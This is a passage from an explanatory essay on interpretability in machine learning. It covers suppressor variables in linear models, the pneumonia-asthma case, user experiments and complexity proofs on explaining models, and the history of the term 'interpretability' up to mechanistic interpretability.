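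Haufe and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they knew where the signal was. They generated 100 data sets with 64 channels each, trained linear classifiers, and found that the ordinary weights had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true pattern of the signal. Penalising large weights so that many of them become zero, a common way to make a linear model easier to read, raised the correlation only to 0.65. A model with few features is easier to work through by hand, but it may still need a noise channel to predict well.

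Their remedy is to calculate the covariance between each feature and the model's output, which is the average of their product when the averages are zero. In the four cases above, this gives (2 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 4 = 1 for x1 and (1 − 1 − 1 + 1) / 4 = 0 for x2, correctly identifying x1 as the only feature related to y. In the simulation, the corrected patterns had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the truth. But the correction requires the data as well as the model, so it can't be calculated from the formula x1 − x2 alone.

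Statisticians call a feature like x2 a suppressor variable. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) give a medical example in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. Suppose a disease is equally common in men and women, but the normal level of its blood marker differs between the sexes. A linear model can diagnose the disease more accurately by subtracting the normal level for the patient's sex. A doctor who saw that the model used sex might wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of the disease. Wilming, Budding and colleagues believe such examples refute the widely accepted idea that linear models are easy to interpret.

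Explanation methods don't reliably solve the problem. The same researchers trained linear classifiers on artificial images of 8 by 8 pixels, in which they had decided which pixels were related to the outcome. Most of the methods they tried, including the popular LIME and SHAP, also highlighted pixels that were only suppressors. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, then derived formulas for a case with two features, where only the first is related to the outcome. If the noise in the features has correlation c and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the weights of the best possible classifier satisfy

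w₂ / w₁ = −c × s₁ / s₂

If the noise terms have equal standard deviations and a correlation of 0.8, the unrelated feature gets a weight 80% as large as the other feature's, with the opposite sign. Its weight is zero only if the noise is uncorrelated. Permutation importance, which measures how much worse predictions become after shuffling one feature's values, also assigns importance to the unrelated feature whenever the noise is correlated.

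Deep networks have no advantage here. Haufe and colleagues note that non-linear models have the same difficulties, and *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the x1 − x2 example to introduce the problem. A network that predicted y from the same two features would also have to use x2 to remove the noise, and a reader would find it harder to see how it did so.

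### Understanding the model or the world

Räz answers Lipton by distinguishing between understanding a model and using a model to understand something in the world. He agrees that weights depend heavily on which features the developer includes, and that engineered features can be a problem. But he thinks these points are about how the model relates to the world, and that people can still understand the model itself.

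This answer also works for the suppressor example, which Räz doesn't discuss. The weight of −1 means that raising x2 by one while leaving x1 alone always lowers the output by one. A reader who knows this understands the formula completely. If she then concludes that x2 is related to y, she is mistaken about the data. Wilming, Budding and colleagues' conclusion is therefore too broad. A linear model can be very easy to understand even when its weights alone are a poor guide to the data. Since interpretability as a property is about understanding the model, Räz successfully defends a good part of the claim.

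He is less convincing on engineered features. Suppose a developer replaces distance and age in the rent formula with a single feature, their product. The model is linear in this feature, but an extra kilometre now lowers the rent more for an old building than for a new one. For a tenant who knows only the distance and the age, the model isn't additive. If the new feature were an obscure mixture of fifty measurements, she couldn't say what the model does with her flat. Even if she knew everything about the housing market, she would still have difficulty understanding the model.

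A weight also gives the effect of changing one feature while the others stay fixed, which may never happen in practice. If the noise n goes from −1 to +1, then x1 and x2 both rise by 2 and the output stays the same. Someone who looked only at the weight on x2 would expect the output to fall by 2. People may need to know how the features change together to predict how even a very simple model will behave.

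Räz's answer also offers little to people who want a model mainly for what it can teach them about something else. The neuroscientists wanted to learn about the brain, not their classifiers. Räz remarks that understanding with a model seems to be the primary concern. *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (Lipton, 2017) calls a linear model interpretable in the sense that it is simple, but "decidedly not" in the sense that it explains what dynamics in the world it depends on. Lipton adds that people often blame the opacity of neural networks for problems that all models trained in this way share, including linear ones, such as being unable to tell an essential correlation from an accidental one.

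### Pneumonia and asthma

The best-known practical argument for readable models comes from a hospital problem described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One system produced readable rules, including one that said patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

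The pattern was real, because asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital had used such a model to decide whom to admit, it might have sent asthmatics home without the treatment that had lowered their death rate.

The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, which reached an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC, a standard measure of accuracy, is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.) The researchers nevertheless chose logistic regression. They could have repaired the asthma problem in the networks, for instance by retraining without asthmatic patients, but they had no way of knowing what similar patterns the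 networks had learned. The logistic regression model had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could see the negative weight on asthma and change it to zero or a positive number.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to data from the project, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. They used a generalised additive model, which replaces the fixed weight of each feature with a curve:

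score = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

The model learns the curves during training, and a doctor can look at each one on a graph. The researchers also added ten terms for pairs of features, such as age and cancer. This model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which combine many decision trees, on the same data. The differences are small, but they show that the researchers did not have to give up accuracy for a readable model.

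The asthma pattern was easy to see in the new model, and the researchers could remove it by deleting or redrawing one graph. They also found that a history of chest pain and chronic lung disease seemed to lower the risk of death, probably for similar reasons. Nobody in the 1990s had recognised this. The graph for heart rate showed that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because the hospitals had entered every normal rate as zero.

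Caruana later points out in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017) that whether the asthma pattern is right or wrong depends on how the model is used. An insurer forecasting deaths should keep it, because asthmatics will continue to receive intensive care, but a hospital deciding whom to admit should remove it. This fits Räz's distinction. The researchers could find out what the model had learned by reading it, but they needed doctors who knew how hospitals treat asthmatics to explain why the pattern existed and when it would be dangerous.

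The case is good evidence that people can catch serious problems by reading a model, but weaker evidence about linear models. The new model was not linear, since the effect of an extra year of age depended on the patient's age, and its ten paired terms meant it wasn't fully additive either. Even logistic regression has Räz's fourth property only for its internal score. An increase in that score from 0 to 1 raises the probability of death from 50% to 73%, while an increase from 3 to 4 raises it only from 95% to 98%. The models were readable because people could look at a few features at a time.

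No one established what the neural networks had learned. Caruana is "pretty sure" that they had picked up the asthma pattern, and he is probably right, but he is inferring this from the other models. A readable model also helps only if someone notices what is odd in it. The researchers in the 1990s already had a readable logistic regression, and if its weights also reflected the pattern for chest pain, they overlooked it.

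Caruana and colleagues also trained a model of the same kind, with 3,956 features and 4,456 terms, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They showed the six terms that added most to the risk for each of three patients, rather than the whole model. A doctor could understand any one of the terms, but nobody could hold all 4,456 in mind, which is the loss of simulatability that Lipton describes.

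### Where the claim holds

Linear models are more algorithmically transparent than deep networks, as long as no feature duplicates the others. They are also more interpretable in Räz's sense, and more simulatable and decomposable, when both kinds of model use the same inputs and people know what those inputs mean. Most people probably have this comparison in mind.

Linear models are not always more simulatable than deep networks, because a compact network can be much easier to work through than a linear model with thousands of features. Neither kind of model is generally more decomposable when the linear model depends on obscure engineered features. Deep networks can do better on some kinds of post-hoc interpretability because they learn rich internal representations that people can visualise, put into words or use to group similar cases. Lipton considers this a clear advantage over linear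 models.

It is undecided whether linear models are better for learning about the world. Lipton thinks they have the better track record in science, but he knows of no theoretical reason why they must. Other definitions of interpretability are based on whether users can predict a model's output or understand the cause of a decision. Looking at formulas can't settle which models are more interpretable in these senses either, because that depends on what people manage to do with the models.

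## What have experiments and proofs shown about simple models?

Researchers have tested what people can do with simple models, and the results favour visible formulas less than one might expect. Most of the detailed experiments date from 2018 and 2019. Since 2020, theoretical computer scientists have compared kinds of model by proving how much computation it takes to answer questions about each kind.

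### Seeing the formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 laypeople estimated the prices of flats on the Upper West Side of New York, most of them with help from a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its formula or only its predictions. The two-feature formula, in dollars, was

price = 350,000 × (number of bathrooms) + 1,000 × (floor area in square feet) − 260,000

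All participants saw the same flats and the same eight facts about each. The two models' rounded predictions also agreed for nearly every flat, so differences in participants' behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten flats and then judged twelve new ones. For each new flat, those who had a model guessed its prediction, saw the actual prediction and then estimated the price themselves. The people who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing its predictions. The published test statistics imply that they beat the other groups by roughly 0.9 standard deviations, a large effect. The effect was about as large in the second experiment, which repeated the first with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high.

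But the people who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst at guessing the model's predictions, behind even those who saw no formula. Seeing the formula helped only when it had few features.

Seeing the two-feature formula didn't make people more willing to follow the model's advice. On ordinary flats, they stayed no closer to the model's predictions than people who used the eight-feature model with its workings hidden. Both groups would have done better, on average, to copy the model. In the first experiment, people who saw the short formula reported slightly more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they didn't follow it more closely.

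The third experiment, with about 1,000 people, used a different measure, the weight of advice, which is how far people move from their first estimate toward the model's prediction. Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has a weight of 0.5. Again the researchers found no significant difference between the short visible formula and the long hidden one. They also found no significant difference between attributing the hidden model's predictions to a model and attributing them to a "human expert".

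To see whether people would catch a serious mistake, the researchers invented a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are, so it priced this flat at $1,516,000. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't. The difference was about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment, 0.3 in the second and nearly 0.4 in the fourth. It didn't appear in the third, where participants had written down their own estimates for all the flats before they saw any model.

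The researchers suspected that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd flat. In the fourth experiment, they warned half of the 800 participants that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those warned, people who saw the formula no longer did significantly worse. This fits their explanation, but it would also fit if people had noticed the extra bathrooms and trusted the formula to allow for them.

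The researchers designed the strange flat by noticing in the formula how much a bathroom added to the predicted price, which would have been harder with a black box. So a visible formula can help someone find a model's weaknesses, even though it can distract someone trying to price a flat. The experiments covered only one linear model and one kind of task, and the participants were not professionals.

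### Working through the calculation

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, compared decision trees, logistic regression models and small neural networks. They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition test and said they had really tried. Each person worked with all three kinds of model. The researchers trained the models on artificial data with two, three or five features, so nobody could use outside knowledge.

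Participants first computed a model's yes-or-no output for a given input. The researchers presented the tree as a flow chart and the other two models as forms with blanks for each multiplication and sum. They then changed one input value slightly and asked for the new output, without giving people blanks to redo the calculation. A person who guessed would get each question right half the time and both right a quarter of the time.

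| Model | Correct output | Correct output after the change | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The trees were clearly the easiest. On the first question, the difference between logistic regression and the networks was not statistically significant. This makes sense, because both models require similar multiplying and adding on a form. The network takes longer, and some people needed more than half an hour. Logistic regression beat the networks on the second question, which asked what a change would do. People did no better than chance on that question with a network.

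These figures don't separate the effect of the kind of model from the effects of its size and presentation. Slack and colleagues counted the operations a computer performs to produce each output, such as 17 for one path through a tree and 32 for a longer path. Longer calculations took people more time, and in the trees they also led to more mistakes. But every network needed more operations than every logistic regression model, so the results don't show whether people struggled with networks themselves or with long calculations. People may also have done well with the trees partly because a flow chart requires no arithmetic.

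Studies have found different rankings. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes work by Andrew Bell and colleagues on models for public policy. They tested whether people could predict a model's output and identify its important features, and asked how well people felt they understood the model. They found that models usually called interpretable had no inherent advantage over black boxes.

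### What slows people down

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) measured which kinds of complexity in a list of rules take people the most time. Participants read if-then rules about what food or medicine would suit imaginary aliens. They had to work out a recommendation from the rules, check whether a given recommendation was correct, or say whether the result of that check would change if an observation changed. The rules varied in length, in the number of newly defined concepts and in how often the same condition appeared.

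They recruited 900 people and kept 367, mainly because the others failed the practice questions. These are their estimates of the extra time people took to answer correctly:

| What the researchers added | Extra time |
|---|---|
| One line of rules | about 1 second |
| One term in the output of each rule | about 2 seconds |
| One new concept | about 6 seconds |
| One repetition of a condition | 1 or 2 seconds, not statistically significant |

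Going from one new concept to five therefore added more than 20 seconds. People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled the concept out each time than when each concept was given a name and defined once, perhaps because they didn't have to look up a definition elsewhere on the screen. The researchers had expected the names to help.

None of these complications had a significant effect on accuracy, but the researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed and already excluded the people who found the task hardest. Participants usually took longer to answer questions about a changed observation than to work out a recommendation, and they made more mistakes.

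Developers use stand-ins, such as the number of rules, to measure interpretability without running an experiment. For these rules, at least, the number of lines is a poor stand-in if some lines introduce new concepts. A developer who shortened a rule list by inventing three new terms could make it slower to use.

### More recent tests

Researchers still ask people to predict what models will do, but now more often from a separate explanation than from the model itself. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants practised on 20 cases and then used heatmaps, which highlight parts of the input, to try to predict an AI's decisions in 20 more. The researchers measured how well people predicted separately from how well they thought they understood the explanations. This is sensible because people in the flat-price experiment felt more confident without behaving differently.

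Trials of new kinds of simple model are sometimes small. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tested a new additive model on 25 people, from novices to experts. The participants always answered questions about the new model before questions about an older one, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison, as the paper acknowledges.

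Since experiments with people are slow and expensive, some researchers have replaced the people with other models. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), one model learns to predict another's outputs with the help of explanations, and a second learns to do so without them. The score for the explanations is

(accuracy with explanations) − (accuracy without explanations)

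If the two accuracies were 80% and 72%, for example, the explanations would score 8 percentage points. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models in this role can bypass the explanations. A language model that can solve the original task may guess the right output even if the explanation is useless, while a person relying on the same explanation might guess wrong.

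### Measuring interpretability by computation

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies how much computation it takes to explain a model's decisions. It counts one kind of model as more interpretable than another, for a particular question, if that question is fundamentally easier to answer for the first kind. The models in its proofs take yes-or-no features and give a yes-or-no output.

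Here is an invented linear model that chooses tenants. Each feature is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

score = 4 × (steady job) + 3 × (savings) + 2 × (reference) − 1 × (pet) − 5

The model accepts anyone with a score of zero or more. An applicant with a job and savings but no reference or pet scores 4 + 3 − 5 = 2, so the model accepts her. Barceló and colleagues study four questions someone might ask about this decision.

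**How few answers would have to change to reverse it?** One change is enough, because losing her job would lower the score by 4, from 2 to −2. Losing her savings would lower it by 3 and getting a pet by 1, while getting a reference would only raise it. To find the smallest number of changes, one starts with the largest reduction and adds the next largest until the result reverses.

**What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees the decision, whatever the other facts are?** If we keep only her job and assume the worst about everything else (no savings, no reference and a pet), the score is 4 − 1 − 5 = −2, so the job isn't enough. No other single fact is enough either, because the job counts for the most. If we keep the job and the savings, the worst possible score is 4 + 3 − 1 − 5 = 1, so those two facts guarantee acceptance.

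**Does a given set of facts guarantee the decision?** This takes just one of the worst-case calculations above.

**If we know only some of the facts, how many possible applicants would the model accept?** Suppose we know only that an applicant has a steady job. The other three answers can combine in eight ways. The model accepts all four combinations that include savings. It also accepts the two that include a reference but no savings, which score 1 without a pet and 0 with one. In total, it accepts six of the eight.

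With a thousand features, a computer could still answer the first three questions quickly by sorting the features by their effect on the score. Sorting doesn't help with the last question, and counting every combination soon becomes impossible, since there are about a trillion for just 40 unknown answers.

Computer scientists call a problem efficiently solvable if the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows an efficient way to find one in every case. For a coNP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a counterexample. Problems that are complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ are probably harder still, and #P-complete problems are hard counting problems. Most experts believe that none of these problems can be solved efficiently, and the comparisons between models depend on standard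 assumptions of this kind.

Barceló and colleagues proved or collected these results for linear models, multilayer neural networks and decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that branches can rejoin:

| Question | Linear models | Decision diagrams | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes that reverse the decision | Efficient | Efficient | NP-complete |
| Smallest set of facts that guarantees it | Efficient | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
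| Whether a given set guarantees it | Efficient | Efficient | coNP-complete |
| Number of accepted combinations | #P-complete | Efficient | #P-complete |

By this measure, linear models are more interpretable than networks for three of the four questions. The two tie on the fourth, counting, but linear models still have an advantage there. A computer can count efficiently for a linear model if the weights are small whole numbers, as in the tenant model, and can always find a good approximation efficiently. Neither is true of networks in general. Linear models and decision diagrams are each more interpretable than the other for one question, so the proofs don't rank either above the other overall.

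A further proof shows that finding the fewest changes is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, if the weights have few digits and another widely held assumption is true. It doesn't show that each extra layer makes the problem harder.

### One decision or every decision

Each of the four questions is about a single case. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, ask similar questions about a model's behaviour as a whole. For the tenant model, one might ask for the smallest set of features that determines the decision for every possible applicant.

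The answer is all four, because each one changes the decision for at least one applicant. This is least obvious for pets, since a pet lowers the score by only 1 and so matters only if the other answers bring the score to exactly zero. An applicant with savings and a reference but no job has a score of 3 + 2 − 5 = 0, so the model accepts them without a pet and rejects them with one. Finding such an applicant means finding weights that add up to a particular total, which is a well-known hard problem when there are many large weights. Bassan and colleagues use that problem to prove that the question is hard for linear models.

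| Smallest set of features that settles... | Linear models | Decision diagrams | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| one decision | Efficient | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| every decision | coNP-complete | Efficient | coNP-complete |

For decision diagrams and networks, finding the smallest set of features that explains every decision is easier than finding the smallest set that explains a single one. A single decision can have an enormous number of alternative explanations from which no fact can be removed, and a computer may have to search through them for the smallest. The model as a whole has only one such set, which a program can find by trying to remove the features one at a time, in any order.

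Linear models therefore lose their advantage over networks on this question, on whether a given set of features determines every decision, and on whether a given feature never matters. However, they gain an advantage on whether changing a particular feature could reverse a decision. Checking this for a single decision is efficient for both kinds of model, but checking whether it holds for every decision is efficient for linear models and coNP-complete for networks.

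The difficulty comes from the cut-off between yes and no, so it doesn't contradict Räz's point that what people learn about a linear model from one case holds for all the others. His point is about the score. The rent formula has no cut-off, so anyone can see that every feature with a non-zero weight affects the rent.

### Additive models, combined models and approximate answers

Later proofs show that small changes to a model or a question can reverse the results. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, studied models that combine the votes of several simpler ones. The questions they studied become computationally hard with just two linear models, but many of them can still be answered efficiently with a small number of decision trees. A developer who adds a second linear model for a little more accuracy may thus lose the computational advantage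 of having a linear model.

*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) studies models with a separate curve for each feature, which are closely related to Caruana's pneumonia models. If every feature has only a few possible values, a computer can efficiently find the smallest set of feature values that guarantees a decision. If features can take any value in a range, this is still efficient when the curves are splines, which are smooth curves made of simple pieces, but it is hard when a neural network or a collection of trees computes each curve. The graphs might look the same to a doctor in both cases.

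A cut-off also affects how hard it is to compute Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features according to how much each contributed. When features have only a few possible values, the computation is efficient for an additive model that predicts a number, but #P-complete for one that uses a cut-off to give a yes or a no.

*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) finds that some explanations are impractical to compute even for decision trees, decision sets and decision lists, although others are feasible under certain conditions. In *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) review results on explanations of what would have changed a decision (counterfactual) or what could have changed without affecting it (semifactual). Such explanations are often hard to compute, and they prove that under certain assumptions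 even approximate ones are hard. They think policymakers who want to require explanations should take this into account.

A deep network can be easy to explain, in a technical sense, if the explanation only has to hold with a certain probability on average. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) considers sets of features that settle a model's decisions with, for example, 90% probability on average. If the probabilities come from a fixed data set, a computer can efficiently find such a set of features for any model, including a neural network. No feature can be dropped from the set it finds, although a smaller set may exist. The corresponding problem for a single decision is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as any NP-complete problem.

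### Proofs and people

Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability, and they point out that most definitions involve human understanding. Ease of computation doesn't always match ease of understanding. For a linear model with a million features, a computer can almost immediately find the fewest changes that would reverse a decision, but a person still can't follow the model. Conversely, counting the accepted applicants is a hard problem for linear models in general, yet it took only a few lines for the tenant model.

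The second mismatch arises because the proofs describe how the work grows as models get larger, and only in the worst case, so they show very little about any particular small model. A neural network with four yes-or-no inputs has only 16 possible input combinations, so anyone could list all its outputs and answer every question above. A large network trained on real data may also be easier to analyse than the awkward networks theorists construct for their proofs.

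The experiments and the proofs both favour linear models over networks for questions about changes to a single case, but they concern different questions. The volunteers in the 2019 study had to say what a given change would do, which a computer can find quickly with either kind of model by running it again. The proofs are about finding the fewest changes that would reverse the decision. The volunteers did much better with trees than with logistic regression, but the proofs favour trees for some questions and linear models for others.

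The experiments show only what people can do with the models and tasks they were given. Slack and colleagues found that people consistently failed with the largest networks they tested, and suggested that people may struggle with any model that needs more than about 100 operations. A large language model performs billions of operations for each word it produces. Volunteers could not work through such a model on a form, so an experiment on people's understanding of it would have to test a much smaller aspect of its behaviour.

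## How did "interpretability" become the name of a field?

Many researchers who study large language models say they work on interpretability, although nobody can follow such a model's whole calculation. The name comes from earlier researchers, who called the models they were building "interpretable". Between about 2016 and 2020, "interpretability" also became a common name for studying models that are hard to understand. Chalmers suspected something like this without citing documents, and the documents mostly support his suspicion.

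### Building models that people can read

In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) describe the older use, in which interpretable machine learning means building models under constraints that make the models' reasoning easier for people to understand. They trace this work back to the expert systems of the 1950s and to the first decision-tree algorithm, which Morgan and Sonquist developed in 1963. Papers on the practical difficulties, such as deciding which definition of interpretability suits a problem, date from the mid-1990s.

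Rudin and colleagues express the aim as a general version of the CORELS formula. Training minimises the model's error plus a penalty for being hard to interpret, and the developer chooses a penalty that suits the problem. For a decision tree, the penalty might be the number of end points where it makes a prediction.

In this tradition, people worked on interpretable machine learning by producing interpretable models, so confusing the field with the property did little harm.

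### Two workshops and a conference track

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) hosted a workshop on "human interpretability in machine learning" in New York on 23 June 2016. Caruana, who had worked on the pneumonia models, was an invited speaker. The word "interpretability" already covered two kinds of work, since the *Proceedings of the 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* include both papers on building interpretable models and papers on explaining models after training. They also include Lipton's complaint that nobody agreed on what the word meant.

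The organisers still gave priority to the older meaning. The 2017 description, ICML's *Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI)*, invites people who study interpretability, develop interpretable algorithms or interpret black boxes. It lists interpreting black boxes as one of ten topics, but ends by calling for methods that produce interpretable models with excellent accuracy, on the grounds that black boxes offer "little comfort" to doctors and judges. The 2020 description, *5th ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI)* by Weller, Xiang and colleagues, kept most of the wording but replaced "predictive models" with "AI systems" and listed "explainability" as a keyword.

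Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, came to the subject differently. They had recently adopted neural networks, which made their systems more accurate but much harder to understand. The first BlackboxNLP workshop met in Brussels on 1 November 2018, according to its proceedings, ACL's *The 2018 EMNLP Workshop BlackboxNLP* (2018). It attracted 75 submissions, and more than 600 people signed up.

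*Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, 2019), written by the workshop's organisers, identifies four main themes. Researchers changed a network's inputs to see how its performance changed, tried to decode information from its internal states, modified its design to make it more explainable, or tested it on simplified languages. Only the third theme resembles the older kind of interpretable machine learning.

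The paper that won the workshop's prize shows how different the other work was. Giulianelli and colleagues studied how a language model keeps track of whether a subject is singular or plural, which it needs to choose between "is" and "are". To find when and where the model represented this information, they trained a small classifier to read it from the model's internal states. When they adjusted those states slightly in the direction that would correct the classifier's mistakes, the language model's predictions improved. They had learned something specific about how the network handles grammatical number, although the network as a whole remained hard to understand.

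Alishahi and colleagues often apply "interpretable" to what researchers get out of a network, such as knowledge or patterns, rather than to the network itself. The verbs in the workshop's title, "analyzing and interpreting", also describe what people do. A month later, Belinkov and Glass (2018) surveyed much the same research in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*. They called it "analysis" and said it had connections to "the broader work on interpretability in machine learning". At that point, NLP researchers could still treat "interpretability" as the name of a neighbouring field.

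The 2020 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main conference in NLP, combined the two names in a new track called "Interpretability and Analysis of Models for NLP". ACL's *The First Call for Papers is Out!* announced the track in 2019. ACL's *2020Q1 Reports* (2020) record 164 submissions to it, about 5% of the conference's 3,429. It was the ninth largest of 25 tracks and received more papers than the three other new tracks put together. The area chairs who helped to select its papers included Lipton, Belinkov and two of the three BlackboxNLP organisers.

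The same reports call the track "Interpretation and Analysis" in one place and "Interpretability and Analysis" in another, so the organisers evidently used the two nouns for the same activity. By 2020, then, a large conference could use "interpretability" for research on models without implying that the models were easy to understand. These titles and descriptions don't show how often researchers used each word in their papers, or who first used "interpretability" for a field.

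### A new definition for an old name

Definitions changed over the same years. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) kept the older field's name but defined it as "the use of machine-learning models for the extraction of relevant knowledge" about relationships in data. Knowledge is relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into the problem they care about. This definition describes something people can do with any kind of model, so despite the field's name, the model does not have to be interpretable.

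Murdoch and colleagues divide interpretable machine learning into two kinds of work. "Model-based interpretability" means building models that readily provide insight into what they have learned, and "post hoc interpretability" means extracting such insight from a model after training. For example, an economist who wants to know what determines rents could fit a linear formula and read its weights, or she could train a deep network and measure how changing each feature affects its predictions. Murdoch and colleagues would call both projects interpretable machine learning, but Rudin and colleagues would use the name only for the first.

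Murdoch and colleagues propose a criterion for each of the two points where errors can enter the economist's work. Predictive accuracy is how well the model fits the data, and descriptive accuracy is how well the interpretation method captures what the model has learned. A network might predict rents better than a linear formula, but she can describe the formula exactly, while any short summary of the network will leave something out. The third criterion is relevancy to the audience, because a tenant and a housing ministry would want to know different things.

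Earlier definitions were about how well a person can understand a model. Descriptive accuracy is close to this, but Murdoch and colleagues use it to judge a method. They based their definition on the activity of interpretation because researchers were calling pictures, sentences and equations "interpretations", and this definition could include all of them. It also let practitioners compare a readable model with a black box plus an explanation by what they would learn from each.

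The definition conflates understanding a model with understanding the world, which Räz separates. Murdoch and colleagues say that if a linear model has only a few nonzero weights, and those weights are stable when the data change slightly, a practitioner can treat the corresponding features as meaningfully related to the outcome. The suppressor example is a counterexample, because the formula x1 − x2 has only two weights and more data would not change either of them, yet x2 on its own is unrelated to the outcome.

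Murdoch and colleagues also call interpretability "a quickly growing field", but a page or so later they still treat it as a property, contrasting black boxes with models that are "easier to interpret". More recent definitions, such as the one by Barez and colleagues, also describe an activity, but one aimed at what models learn rather than at the relationships in the data.

### "Explainable AI" and the end of a distinction

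Murdoch and colleagues mention in passing that some of this research is called "explainable AI" (XAI). Rudin and colleagues date that label to about 2016. They say it grew out of work that began in the mid-1990s, in which researchers explained a black box by approximating it with a simpler model.

They complain that people then used the label for everything, including the much older work on building readable models. "Interpretable ML is not a subset of XAI," they write. In most of the literature, they say, researchers assume that a developer will explain a black box, and don't consider whether a readable model would have been as accurate. If a survey lists both approaches as kinds of explainable AI, a hospital may conclude that either is acceptable.

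They illustrate the difference with three estate agents who price a house. The first gives only the price. The second says that the price comes from the roof and the back garden, but doesn't explain how. The third shows what comparable houses sold for and how their roofs and gardens compare. The second agent is like a saliency map, a popular kind of explanation that highlights the pixels that mattered most to a network's output. The third is like an interpretable model. A buyer who wanted to dispute the price would have little to argue with in the second agent's explanation, but could challenge the third agent's comparisons.

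Rudin and colleagues are right that people were building readable models before the term "explainable AI" appeared, and that the difference between these models and post-hoc explanations matters to users. But "interpretability" was also being used for both kinds of work, so the people who built readable models were losing exclusive use of their own word too. The ICML organisers had used it for both, and Lipton wrote of "post-hoc interpretability" in the same year that "explainable AI" appeared.

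In an appendix, Saphra and Wiegreffe explain why many researchers stopped separating interpretation from explanation. Under Rudin's division, people can interpret a model designed to be readable, but can only explain a large neural network. Anyone who calls research on large networks "interpretability" has set this division aside. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, researchers first rejected the argument against explaining black boxes and then gave up the distinction between the words. In their account, the argument lost support because, as AI became more capable, models designed to be readable often performed worse and did not always guarantee human understanding.

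Rudin and colleagues dispute the first reason. They see no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and say that most kinds of model do about equally well on ordinary tables of data. The two positions are easier to reconcile if they concern different models. The case for readable models remains strong for tables of patients or loans, but developers have had no readable substitute for the largest language models. A researcher who wants to understand one of those has to study the opaque model.

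This explanation of the change in vocabulary is plausible, but it takes up one footnote and rests on a few citations rather than on a study of how people used the words. It also oversimplifies the change. Miller already treated "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms in 2017, so some writers never distinguished the terms in the first place. Others, including Chalmers and Gambhir et al., still distinguish them, but not in the way Rudin does.

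### Olah's "mechanistic interpretability"

Chris Olah, who led work on understanding neural networks at Google and OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, named part of the field "mechanistic interpretability". Saphra and Wiegreffe found the first public use of the term in a series of articles that he and others at OpenAI began publishing in March 2020.

At the time, much of machine learning was about images, where "interpretability" mostly meant saliency maps. Some researchers had begun to doubt that these maps showed what networks were really doing. In 2024 social media posts, which Saphra and Wiegreffe quote, Olah recalled a senior colleague at Google telling him that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah wanted a name that would persuade such people that his work was different. He wrote the posts several years after these events, but criticism of saliency maps published in 2018 and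 2019 makes his account believable.

He was studying circuits, which are groups of connected units that together carry out a task inside a network. Given a photograph of a car, a saliency map might highlight the wheels and windows, but it would not show how the network uses them. An analysis of circuits can explain part of that calculation. It would look for the units that detect wheels, trace their connections to a unit that detects cars, and read from the weights how the network combines them. In one network, the car detector responded when wheel detectors were active below the car and other visual signals also fit a car.

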